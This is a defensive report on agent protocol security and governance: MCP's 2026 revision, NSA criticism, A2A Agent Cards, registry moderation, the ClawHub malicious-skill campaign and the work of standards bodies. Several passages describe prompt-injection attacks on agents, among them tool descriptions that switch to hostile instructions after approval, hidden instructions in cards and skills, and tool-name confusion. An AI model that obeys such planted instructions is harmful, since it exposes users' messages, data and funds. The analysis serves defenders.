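Clients should also give their name and version, but nobody verifies these, and the specification warns developers not to rely on them for security. No standard field identifies the model, so a tool server still can't reliably admit only certain models.

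Gateways benefit more from two new headers, which are short labels at the top of a web request. One gives the method, such as a tool call, and the other gives the tool's name. A gateway that blocks the `pay_booking` tool can now read that name from the header without searching the message body.

A client could deceive a gateway that relies on headers by putting `search_hotels` in the header and `pay_booking` in the body. The gateway would allow a search, but the tool server would make a payment. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the tool server to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. Servers on older versions of the protocol don't make this comparison, so gateways that rely on headers should reject requests that use those versions.

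A tool server's developer can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. If the hotel's price appeared there as a whole number, the gateway could apply the travel company's €500 limit without reading the body. Passwords and personal data should stay out of headers, where every system along the route can see them. The headers go only to tool servers that agents reach over the web, not to those that run as programs on the agent's own computer.

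Another change protects logins. Many tool servers leave logins to a separate authorisation server, which issues the access token. An agent with many tools may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, and a hostile one could trick the client into handing over a login code that an honest one had issued. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the defence:

1. Before the user logs in, the client records the web address that identifies the expected authorisation server, known as the issuer.
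2. After the login, the response names the issuer that sent it.
3. The client compares the two addresses character by character and rejects the response if they differ.

A gap remains because the client still proceeds when a response doesn't name the authorisation server, if that server has not announced that it names itself in responses. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version. Clients must also stop presenting one authorisation server's credentials to another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these changes apply long-established login practices to agents rather than introducing new ones.

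The revision also changes how applications identify themselves. Under the old method, an application could register itself the first time it contacted an authorisation server. The preferred method now uses a web address as the application's ID, and the server fetches a description of the application from that address. The server can then decide which applications to accept based on who controls the address. However, the ID identifies only the application, not the agent inside it. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that 200 agents running in one application would share one identity. Tigera sells software that gives each agent its own identity.

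Tool servers can also now ask for confirmation during a call. The server replies that it needs more information, and the client sends the request again with the answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. But the server can't verify who answered, so a harness could let the model confirm without asking a person.

Sampling, one of the features the maintainers deprecated, lets a tool server ask the harness to run a model for it. They advise tool servers to call a model provider directly instead. This may reduce oversight, because sampling requests pass through the operator's harness and direct calls don't. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also lists a logging feature as deprecated and suggests OpenTelemetry, an outside standard, as a replacement. Deprecated features keep working for at least 12 months.

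Finally, the revision formalises optional extensions, which work only if both the client and the server support them. One lets a company's IT department decide which tool servers its staff's agents may use. Another lets tools display interactive panels inside an AI application. These panels run in a sandbox, but Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could still use one to display a convincing password prompt.

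### Tool annotations

A tool server can attach labels, called annotations, that describe what each tool does. MCP has had four such hints since March 2025, and each has a cautious default that applies when a server omits it.

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
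| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

A harness might use a tool's annotations to skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But the server's author writes the annotations, and a hostile author could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

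Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the argument behind this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation "knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed, so the rule offers little protection against a hostile server that someone installed by mistake.

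Annotations are more useful when a company runs both the agent and its tool servers, because it knows who wrote them and can use them in its gateway's rules. Even accurate annotations can miss dangers that come from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. A stranger could write text that instructs such an agent to send out the private data.

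In March 2026, developers had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would help a client notice such combinations. The maintainers judge a new annotation by whether it would still be useful if some servers got it wrong. If safety depends on an annotation being true, they recommend enforcing it with a control such as blocking the tool's network access.

### What the NSA criticised

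In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance that argues the protocol spread faster than its security developed and that its safety depends on how carefully each developer implements it. The maintainers had settled the contents of the protocol's July revision by 21 May, so the changes that address the NSA's points are probably not a response to the guidance.

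| Concern in May | After the July revision |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | Still optional |
| An attacker can take over a session | Protocol sessions no longer exist |
| Tool servers can send requests to the client | Servers can ask for input only in reply to a client's request |
| Few rules on renewing and revoking tokens | Some new guidance on renewing tokens |
| Many developers log little or nothing | Optional tracing numbers, but logging is still only a recommendation |
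| Tools can change after a user approves them | Still possible without new approval |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional (first row), and the 2026 version repeats the same wording. This limits the value of the new login checks, because strict rules, such as rejecting tokens meant for other servers, apply only to tool servers that use authorisation. The NSA found that many implementations had no authentication.

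The agency illustrates the last row with an attack that researchers demonstrated on WhatsApp. They connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp tool server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched to hostile instructions after its second use. The new instructions led the agent to expose the user's messages.

Under the July revision, a server's list of tools may still change. The server should notify clients that have asked for updates, but nothing requires the harness to ask the user for approval again. A harness could store a copy of each tool description the user approved and ask again if the description changed. This check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp attack, but it would miss a server that changed its code without changing its description.

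The NSA advises operators not to wait for the protocol to improve. It recommends running tools in sandboxes, filtering outgoing traffic, digitally signing sensitive messages, and logging the exact arguments and identities for every call.

### Finding out who authorised an action

On 30 September 2026 the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an analysis of MCP's weak record-keeping. Duraphe writes that most companies assume they could find out what an agent had done wrong and who had authorised it, until they have an incident and start looking. He welcomes the extension that lets IT departments grant and revoke agents' access centrally, but argues that MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

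The criticism is slightly too strong on tracing, since the July revision did define where to put tracing numbers. It is right about accountability, because a tracing number can show that a hotel search and a payment belonged to the same errand, but not who approved the payment or which rule allowed it. Companies that follow the specification exactly may have no record of either.

The problem grows when agents delegate to each other. If the travel company's agent passes a booking to a second agent, which calls a tool server, the server may receive a valid token from the second agent but no information about the traveller. Tigera argues that a protocol should stay narrow and leave such records to the systems around the agent. Tigera has a commercial interest in that view, but it also fits the evidence from gateways, which can log every call an agent makes through them, whether or not the agent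 cooperates.

### Agent Cards and authentication in A2A

In A2A, an agent's card tells other agents where to send work and how to log in. The documentation for AG2, an agent framework, warns that an attacker who can alter the card could redirect work to another address, remove the login requirement or claim abilities the agent doesn't have. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two such attacks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the receiving agent's model then reads.

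If the card has a digital signature, the receiving software can use the signer's public key to check that nobody has changed the card since it was signed. This works even if the card has passed through a registry or sat in storage. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, however, both the signature and the description of login methods are optional.

The receiver also has to decide which signers to trust, because a fraudster can correctly sign a card for a fraudulent agent. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that the card is intact, but not that the agent is safe or reliable.

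A2A leaves login to ordinary web methods such as API keys and OAuth, the system MCP also uses. Agents obtain credentials separately and send them alongside the message, so the message itself doesn't identify the user or the calling agent.

Few organisations seem to follow even the basic format. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that published an Agent Card, but software that followed the standard could read only ten of the cards.

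### Five protocols compared

Some researchers want protocols to do much more. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, considered groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents that must agree whether a system meets legal requirements. They listed six things a protocol would need to define for this:

- Membership: who may join the group, in what role, and how to remove them.
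- Deliberation: how agents make claims and challenge each other's.
- Voting: how the group turns individual positions into a decision.
- Dissent: how the final record preserves minority views.
- Human escalation: when and how a decision goes to a person.
- Audit: a record that reveals tampering and allows someone to reconstruct the decision.

They compared these requirements with the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026. No protocol fully met any of the six. MCP partly met the audit requirement, and A2A partly met the membership requirement. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol partly met membership and deliberation. ERC-8004, a proposal for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, partly met membership and audit. The Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents, met none even partly. None of the five provided for voting,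 dissent or human escalation.

Each protocol received two points for a requirement it fully met and one for a requirement it partly met, and the highest score was 2 out of 12. A protocol can score low and still do what its designers intended. The designers of MCP wanted to connect models to tools, and an agent that books hotels doesn't need a vote. The important gaps for preventing misuse are in human escalation and audit.

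Some of the judgements are also debatable. MCP already let a tool server ask a person for input during a task, but Kang and Diponegoro did not count this as escalation because the protocol doesn't define when a decision must go to a person. They gave MCP partial credit for audit in part because its sessions kept track of a connection, but the July revision has since removed those sessions.

Kang and Diponegoro assessed only what each protocol defines, so an operator could still add all six features in its own software. They argue for putting the features in the protocol so that products from different makers could share the same approval requests and audit records. This would help operators who want oversight, but it wouldn't compel anyone else to adopt oversight.

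### Could a protocol prohibit misuse?

If MCP's maintainers added a rule against using agents for fraud, they could not enforce it themselves, because they write the specification and never see the messages. Their conformance tests check whether a software kit handles messages correctly, but a fraudster can use a kit that passes every test.

A tool server receives individual calls, and a fraudulent hotel booking can look like an honest one. The protocol's maintainers could require clients to state the purpose of every request, but the server could check only that the client had filled in the field, so a fraudster could write "travel booking".

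A rule that requires evidence of permission would be easier to enforce. For example, the protocol could require every payment to carry an approval that the traveller had signed with a key on their phone. The tool server could check the signature, which the agent could not forge without access to the key. This check would stop an agent from paying without approval, whichever model it ran on. The signature wouldn't prove that the traveller understood the payment or that the payment was lawful.

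Security rules for tool servers can be easier to write than rules about users' intentions, but they may quickly become outdated. In June, Syed (2026) proposed several such rules in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. One rule would forbid servers from handling tool calls before the opening exchange between client and server had finished, but the July revision of MCP removed that exchange. Syed also warns that rules for a single protocol can miss attacks that cross between protocols. For example, a hidden instruction could enter through an MCP tool and then spread when the agent delegates work through A2A.

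A client that breaks a protocol rule loses access to the servers that enforce it. A travel-booking agent that couldn't supply signed approvals would be nearly useless if every airline and hotel required them, but it would lose little if only a few did. Compatibility with older software weakens enforcement further. Model Context Protocol's software kit lets a server accept or reject clients on older versions, and a server that accepts them can't rely on them to follow the newer rules. The unreadable Agent Cards suggest that developers often neglect a rule when breaking it has few consequences for them.

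Attackers who control both the harness and the tool servers, like the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, can remove a check from both, and the two will still work together.

MCP is open source, so anyone could also publish a copy, known as a fork, without the rule. A fork would not get a fraudster's agent into a bank that accepted only the official version. But if the rule also burdened legitimate developers, they might adopt the fork and offer their own tool servers through it. The rule would then be less effective even against people who depend on other companies' tools. A misuse rule in a protocol is therefore most likely to last if the services that agents need would want to enforce it anyway, as a bank would if the rule required proof that a customer approved a payment.

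## Tool and skill registries as gatekeepers

The maintainers of MCP never see most of the tool servers that developers build with it. A registry's operator, by contrast, sees each submission and can refuse to list a tool or remove it later. Either decision affects everyone who gets tools from the registry, whichever model their agent runs on.

### From submission to removal

MCP's maintainers launched the official MCP Registry in September 2025. It holds descriptions of tool servers, not the servers themselves. Each entry gives a server's name and its location, which is either a package in a public software catalogue such as PyPI or a web address. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains how an entry gets there. If an airline wanted to publish a server for booking flights, the process would look like this:

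1. The airline proves that it controls the name it wants to use. To publish under `com.example`, for instance, it must show that it controls the domain example.com. A developer without a domain can use a GitHub account.
2. The airline also proves that it controls the package the entry points to, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026).
3. The registry lists the server without scanning its code. It relies on the software catalogues, and on the marketplaces that copy its entries, to do that.
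4. Marketplaces copy the entry, typically within about an hour, and can add ratings or scan results of their own.
5. When the airline changes the server, it can publish a new version of the entry.
6. If someone reports the server as malicious, the maintainers can change its status to "deleted". The entry usually stays readable, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* leaves each marketplace to decide whether to drop it.

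Proof of identity stops a fraudster from publishing under the airline's name, but the fraudster can still buy a similar domain and publish under that.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but it keeps servers with security vulnerabilities. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

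### How registries differ

The official registry doesn't accept servers that only one company's staff can reach, so a company that wants to list its internal tools has to run a private registry. If the private registry uses the same interface as the official one, existing harnesses can read it. Administrators can set some harnesses, such as GitHub Copilot, to accept only the servers in a chosen registry, which then works as a list of permitted tools that the harness enforces.

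AI applications such as Claude and ChatGPT have their own directories of connectors, which are tool servers that users can add from inside the application. When the official registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected marketplaces like these to set their own standards. The application's maker also runs the harness, so it could block a connector removed from the directory even for users who had already added it.

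ClawHub is the public marketplace where users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, get skills to install on their own computers. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can hide or block a listing and ban its publisher. A ban also hides the publisher's other skills, according to OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation*.

| Registry | What it checks | Who can remove an entry | Does removal reach installed copies? |
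|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Control of the name and package | The registry's maintainers | No |
| Private company registry | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Only if the harness or gateway also blocks the tool |
| Connector directory | Whatever the application's maker chooses | The application's maker | It can, because the maker runs the harness |
| ClawHub | Code and instructions, with several scanners | ClawHub's moderators | No, users have to delete their copies |

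### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026. Many users gave it access to their files, email and passwords, then installed skills to extend what it could do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, then used his own OpenClaw agent to help him audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to come from one campaign.

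Most of the skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which was malware that could steal saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services.

By 16 February, Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on ClawHub. Antiy CERT had already counted 1,184 on 5 February, probably because it included skills that ClawHub had since removed. Two of the 12 accounts responsible had uploaded 90% of the skills Antiy counted.

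There seems to be no reliable count of victims. Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious skills still on the site had 14,285 downloads between them. However, the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills look popular, so the number of people affected may be much lower.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, quickly added a way to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. Hiding a skill did not protect people who had already installed it. Antiy CERT advised them to delete the skill and change their passwords. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some early skills installed malware that kept running after the user removed the skill.

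### What scanning catches

In February, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every skill. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into one file and calculates a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that fingerprint, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the file, and a language model reads the instructions and code to work out what they would do.

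ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal rates as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

OpenClaw warned that virus scanning would not catch everything. A skill can do harm through ordinary English instructions to the agent, with no malicious code to detect.

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two delivered malware that stole data, and a third hid malware in a file too large for some scanners to process. A fourth gave financial advice that steered users to products on which its author earned a commission. The fifth had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its author buy a new token before everyone else. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

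In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. An AI agent now gives the final verdict on a skill after weighing its history and the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own code scanner.

The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. OpenClaw reports that all three flagged only 468 of 67,453. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills, but only 14 of the 206 that the AI agent judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. The two may differ because SkillSpector mainly detects skills that could do damage, while VirusTotal mainly detects known malware. But the agent saw the scanners' results when it judged the skills, so its verdicts can't show which scanner is more accurate.

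Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three scanners with human judgement. They sampled 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose exact files they could verify. Two reviewers, who could not see the scanners' results, decided whether each skill needed closer human review. An AI-based scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal caught 25%, and a code scanner caught 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

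These figures show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. They don't mean that a quarter of the approved skills were malware, because the reviewers' standard was broader than malice. User reviews add little evidence, since 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had neither a star nor a comment.

### How common bad tools are

Later studies found a much smaller share of malicious skills than Koi Security had. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used automated analysis to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills on ClawHub, then tested them and reviewed the evidence by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and manually checked the 620 skills its detector flagged.

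| Source | Skills examined | Found malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| OpenClaw, June 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills*, March 2026 | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

The counts come from different methods and include only what the researchers detected, so the table doesn't measure how fast the problem shrank. But ClawHub's removals made a difference. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills from April were still identifiable in its records, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

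Removal works well partly because a few publishers are responsible for most of the known malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. Banning a handful of accounts can therefore remove hundreds of skills, although the attackers can open new accounts. Scanning before publication is less dependable. Of the 400 malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three registries that advertised security checks.

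With tool servers, the larger problem seems to be carelessness. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August and scanned the code of the 14,353 for which he could obtain it. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%. Kraishan then checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand and corrected the result for each type of weakness:

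corrected share = share of servers flagged × share of checked flags that were right

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network connections without proper access controls. About 71% of the flags that were checked were correct, so the corrected share is 6.8%. The scanner also flagged 1.06% of servers for a flaw that could let an attacker run commands, but only 17% of those flags were correct, so the corrected share is 0.18%. Across all the serious types of flaw, the corrected share is about 7.6%.

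The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed, so the true figure could be higher. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, an attack researchers have often demonstrated, but it would have missed well-disguised ones. A server's popularity was a poor predictor of its safety.

The choice of registry may matter. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) applied one detector to four marketplaces and found that 1.2% to 4.4% of servers were vulnerable, depending on the marketplace.

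A server's code doesn't show how its operator has set it up, so Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July for *Exposed by Design* and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. He also found that 91.8% of the servers did not use OAuth, the standard login system. Some may not need it, since a server that only gives weather forecasts has little to protect. Finally, 41.6% of the servers he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

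### Ways around a registry's checks

Similar or identical names can mislead people and models. The ClawHub attackers published 29 skills under names such as "clawhubb", which caught users who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software. A model can confuse two tools that have the same name on different servers. *A First Look* describes an email tool whose description tells the model to use another tool called `mark_email_as_handled`. If a second server offered a tool with that name, the model might call the wrong one and give it private information. The official registry can't prevent this because it controls server names but not tool names. A harness can reduce the risk by adding the server's name to each tool's name.

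Tools can also change after someone approves them, as in the WhatsApp attack that the NSA described. Kraishan compared successive entries for 8,900 servers with more than one published version. In 40.6% of cases, the publisher had changed the server's description or destination but not its identifiers. Of these servers, 370 had moved to a different web host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but the registry's records don't show whether a move was routine or a takeover.

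These figures understate how much servers change. The official registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so a server could rewrite them without leaving a trace there. Kraishan recommends that the registry record these descriptions and that harnesses ask users to approve a server again if it moves to another host. Until then, a harness can store the address the user approved and warn the user if it changes.

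A skill's fingerprint reveals changes to its files, but not to material it fetches later. The skill that gave financial advice downloaded its list of products from its author's website each time someone used it, so the author could change the recommendations without publishing a new version. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists digital signing as a proposed final step in ClawHub's checks. A signature could prove that an installed skill is the one ClawHub scanned, but not that a website the skill uses is still safe.

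The simplest way around a registry is to install a tool from somewhere else. Many harnesses let users add a tool server by entering its address, or a skill by copying a folder. Attackers can also use a listed skill to send people outside the registry, as the ClawHub attackers did when they told users to download a helper program. A company can prevent much of this by limiting what its staff's harnesses can connect to and what their computers can install, but nobody imposes those limits on someone who runs an agent on their own laptop.

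### Bad tools and bad users

These checks protect users from bad tools but do much less to stop people from misusing good ones, because a registry's operator examines a tool before anyone uses it and never sees the tasks it is used for.

The official registry's rule against hacking tools is difficult to apply because a program that searches a network for weak points is useful to both attackers and a company's own security staff. If the maintainers interpret the rule broadly, they remove tools that defenders need, but a narrow interpretation leaves tools that attackers can use.

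Users who want to avoid malware have good reason to stay with a registry that checks its tools. But if the registry removes a tool that someone wants for breaking into a network, that person will look for it elsewhere or build one with a model's help, as most of the hackers in Guru and colleagues' study did.

### Vetting the users of dangerous tools

Restricting who can use a few dangerous tools may be better than removing those tools from registries. The registry would still list the tool, but the tool server would accept calls only from people who had proved their identity and a legitimate need. These people might be biology researchers at a laboratory with an approved safety programme, or cybersecurity staff whose employer has authorised them to test its network.

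Unlike Anthropic's limits on who can use Mythos 5.1, a restriction on the tool still applies when the user switches to another company's model.

Restricting access to a tool works mainly when people cannot copy it. If approved users can download a protein-design program, any of them can pass it on, and vetting later users achieves little. When a tool runs as a service on its owner's computers, the owner can refuse any call. Such a service is hard to replace if it depends on private data or laboratory equipment. As with a model's refusal, the restriction prevents misuse only if the alternatives are too poor or too much trouble to use.

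Vetting also excludes some people with good reasons to use the tool, especially students, independent researchers and small laboratories that can't easily prove who they are. Approved users can also share their access, as the developer of the banned life-science platform did with Claude. A tool server's operator can make sharing harder by issuing short-lived credentials that each cover one person and one project, and by looking for unusual patterns of use.

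In cybersecurity, the operator can sometimes check the task as well as the person. The operator of a hosted scanner can require users to prove that they control a network before the scanner tests it, much as the MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control a domain. This would block many attacks without anyone having to judge the user's character. Biology has no equally simple test, because the same analysis of a virus could help someone develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Restrictions there have to rely more on the researcher's institution and on human review of the project.

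## The bodies that govern agent standards

A registry decides which tools to list, but it doesn't write the rules for how agents connect to them. Anthropic controlled one set of these rules, MCP, until 9 December 2025, when it gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, set up the new body with MCP and two other projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, these were AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, and goose, an open-source agent framework from the payments company Block.

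By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation hosted ten projects, including A2A and Open Responses (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). OpenAI contributed Open Responses, which is meant to standardise how applications communicate with models from different providers. A formal standard for this communication could make models even easier to replace.

### Members, dues and votes

The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 member organisations in October, up from 146 in February. Members get publicity, event discounts and training vouchers, but the tiers differ mainly in how much say members have.

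| Tier | Dues | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can nominate people to committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

These are the Agentic AI Foundation's prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. All tiers can propose working groups.

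The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation limits the tier to eight, so no other company can currently buy a guaranteed seat. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, explains in a February update, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), that the board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member to review projects that want to join. A project needs a majority of the committee's votes, at least five of the eight, and then the board's approval.

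Neither body votes on changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's governance rules leave those to its maintainers, who serve as individuals, and reserve no seats for companies. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. A company therefore can't get a vote by paying dues, though it can employ someone who has one.

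### A safety proposal from draft to adoption

One login check in MCP's July revision requires a client to confirm that a login response came from the authorisation server it expected. The check began as a proposal that Emily Lauber submitted on 25 March, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had already published a defence against this attack in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, which defines a field that identifies the authorisation server. Lauber reused that field because developers already had tools for it. She rejected another known defence, which gives each authorisation server its own return address, because an MCP application publishes a fixed description that can't list an address for every server.

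Lauber's proposal only recommends that authorisation servers send the field, because some servers don't send it and a client that required it would reject their logins.

Paul Carleton, a Core Maintainer who works at Anthropic, sponsored the proposal. ClawdBytes (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted it on 5 May and added it to the specification on 17 May. On 22 May, Carleton added automated tests to the Model Context Protocol's test suite. In one test, the server sends an address that matches the expected address only after reformatting, and the client must reject it. The tests don't cover the two rules for authorisation servers, because the suite couldn't yet run a full login against one.

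The check shipped in the 28 July release, about four months after Lauber proposed it. McCaffrey (2026) writes in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that it closes off a whole class of attacks.

Under the current process, a working group normally has to sponsor a proposal before formal review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* also require a working prototype before the Core Maintainers can accept the proposal. If the proposal changes behaviour that software can observe, each MUST and SHOULD needs an automated test or a documented reason for leaving it out. The maintainers close a proposal that has had no sponsor for 180 days, but its author can revive it by finding a sponsor.

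The five proposals for new tool annotations have made less progress. According to Model Context Protocol, Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of one because he couldn't see how the labels would change a client's behavior. None of the five appears in Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which includes one created as late as 5 October 2026, but the maintainers haven't necessarily rejected them. Lauber's proposal was probably easier to adopt because a client can do the check itself, while most annotations are useful only if the tool server's author is honest.

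### Work at the IETF, W3C and NIST

Other standards bodies are working on different parts of the same problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF groups working on AI. AIPREF is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may train on their content, but it won't check whether companies comply. Web Bot Auth is designing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

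The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for web pages and browsers. One of its community groups drafted WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not official W3C standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what those agents may access. NIST has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate.

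| Work | Status | Overlap with the foundation's projects |
|---|---|---|
| IETF login standards | In use | MCP builds on them |
| IETF Web Bot Auth | In progress in October 2026 | Agent identity |
| IETF AIPREF | In progress in October 2026 | Little |
| Syed's IETF draft on MCP security | One person's submission, due to expire on 3 December 2026 | Security rules for tool servers |
| W3C WebMCP | Community group draft | Offering tools to agents |
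| NIST paper on agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | Agent identity and permissions |

Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than she thought people might expect. The main overlap with the Agentic AI Foundation is in identity, where the foundation has its own working group. If these bodies choose incompatible methods, a bank or website might have to support several to recognise agents reliably.

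### What a standards body can enforce

A standards body can define what counts as following its standard, publish tests for it, and control the use of its name. MCP's licence allows anyone to copy and change the specification, but LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP belongs to, has rules for using its projects' trademarks. LF Projects could object if someone removed a security rule and still called the result MCP.

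Defaults in official software may have more effect than the written rules, because defaults reach developers who never read the specification. In October, Delimarsky reported 4.17 billion MCP downloads (McDaniel, *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, 2026). The maintainers aim to assess reports of critical security flaws within two days and fix the flaws within seven.

But the foundation can't see agents' messages, compel a developer to use MCP or install a fix, or fine or suspend a user. A standard becomes an obligation only when someone with power over developers or operators demands it:

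- Large buyers can refuse to buy a product that fails the tests. American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Royal Bank of Canada are Gold members, so they can help shape standards that they may later require from suppliers.
- Regulators can write a standard into law or reward companies that follow it. US federal agencies must follow some NIST security standards. Under the EU's AI Act, following an officially recognised European standard creates a presumption that a company has met the matching legal requirement.
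- Insurers can make a control, such as keeping logs of agents' actions, a condition of cover.
- Dominant applications can refuse to connect to software that breaks a rule, as browsers do with websites' security certificates. If ChatGPT and Claude rejected tool servers that lacked authorisation, most developers who wanted to reach their users would add it.

The first three work best on businesses that need customers, licences or insurance. They have little effect on someone who runs a private harness with an open-weight model, though that person would still have to meet the requirements of any service the agent used.

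### The dispute over who writes the rules

Supporters of the foundation argue that neutral governance keeps any one provider from taking control. McDaniel reports that Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, made this case in October. Anyone could copy the code of MCP and goose, but their original owners still controlled the trademarks and the plans for future versions. Other companies had to trust a competitor not to change direction or close off an important part of either project.

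The voting rules support this argument for the foundation as a whole, since no company has more than one of the eight seats on the Technical Committee. The argument is weaker for MCP. Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. They have a veto, and only they can propose changes to MCP's governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve such a change, but the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers. Anthropic doesn't own these positions, though, because a maintainer who changes employer keeps the role. Other companies could also fork MCP if they thought a veto served only Anthropic.

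Critics object that the largest companies write the rules. The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho replied to Cornejo's post *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) on a W3C mailing list, writing that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". The membership terms largely support his criticism, because only Platinum members sit on the committee that reviews new projects.

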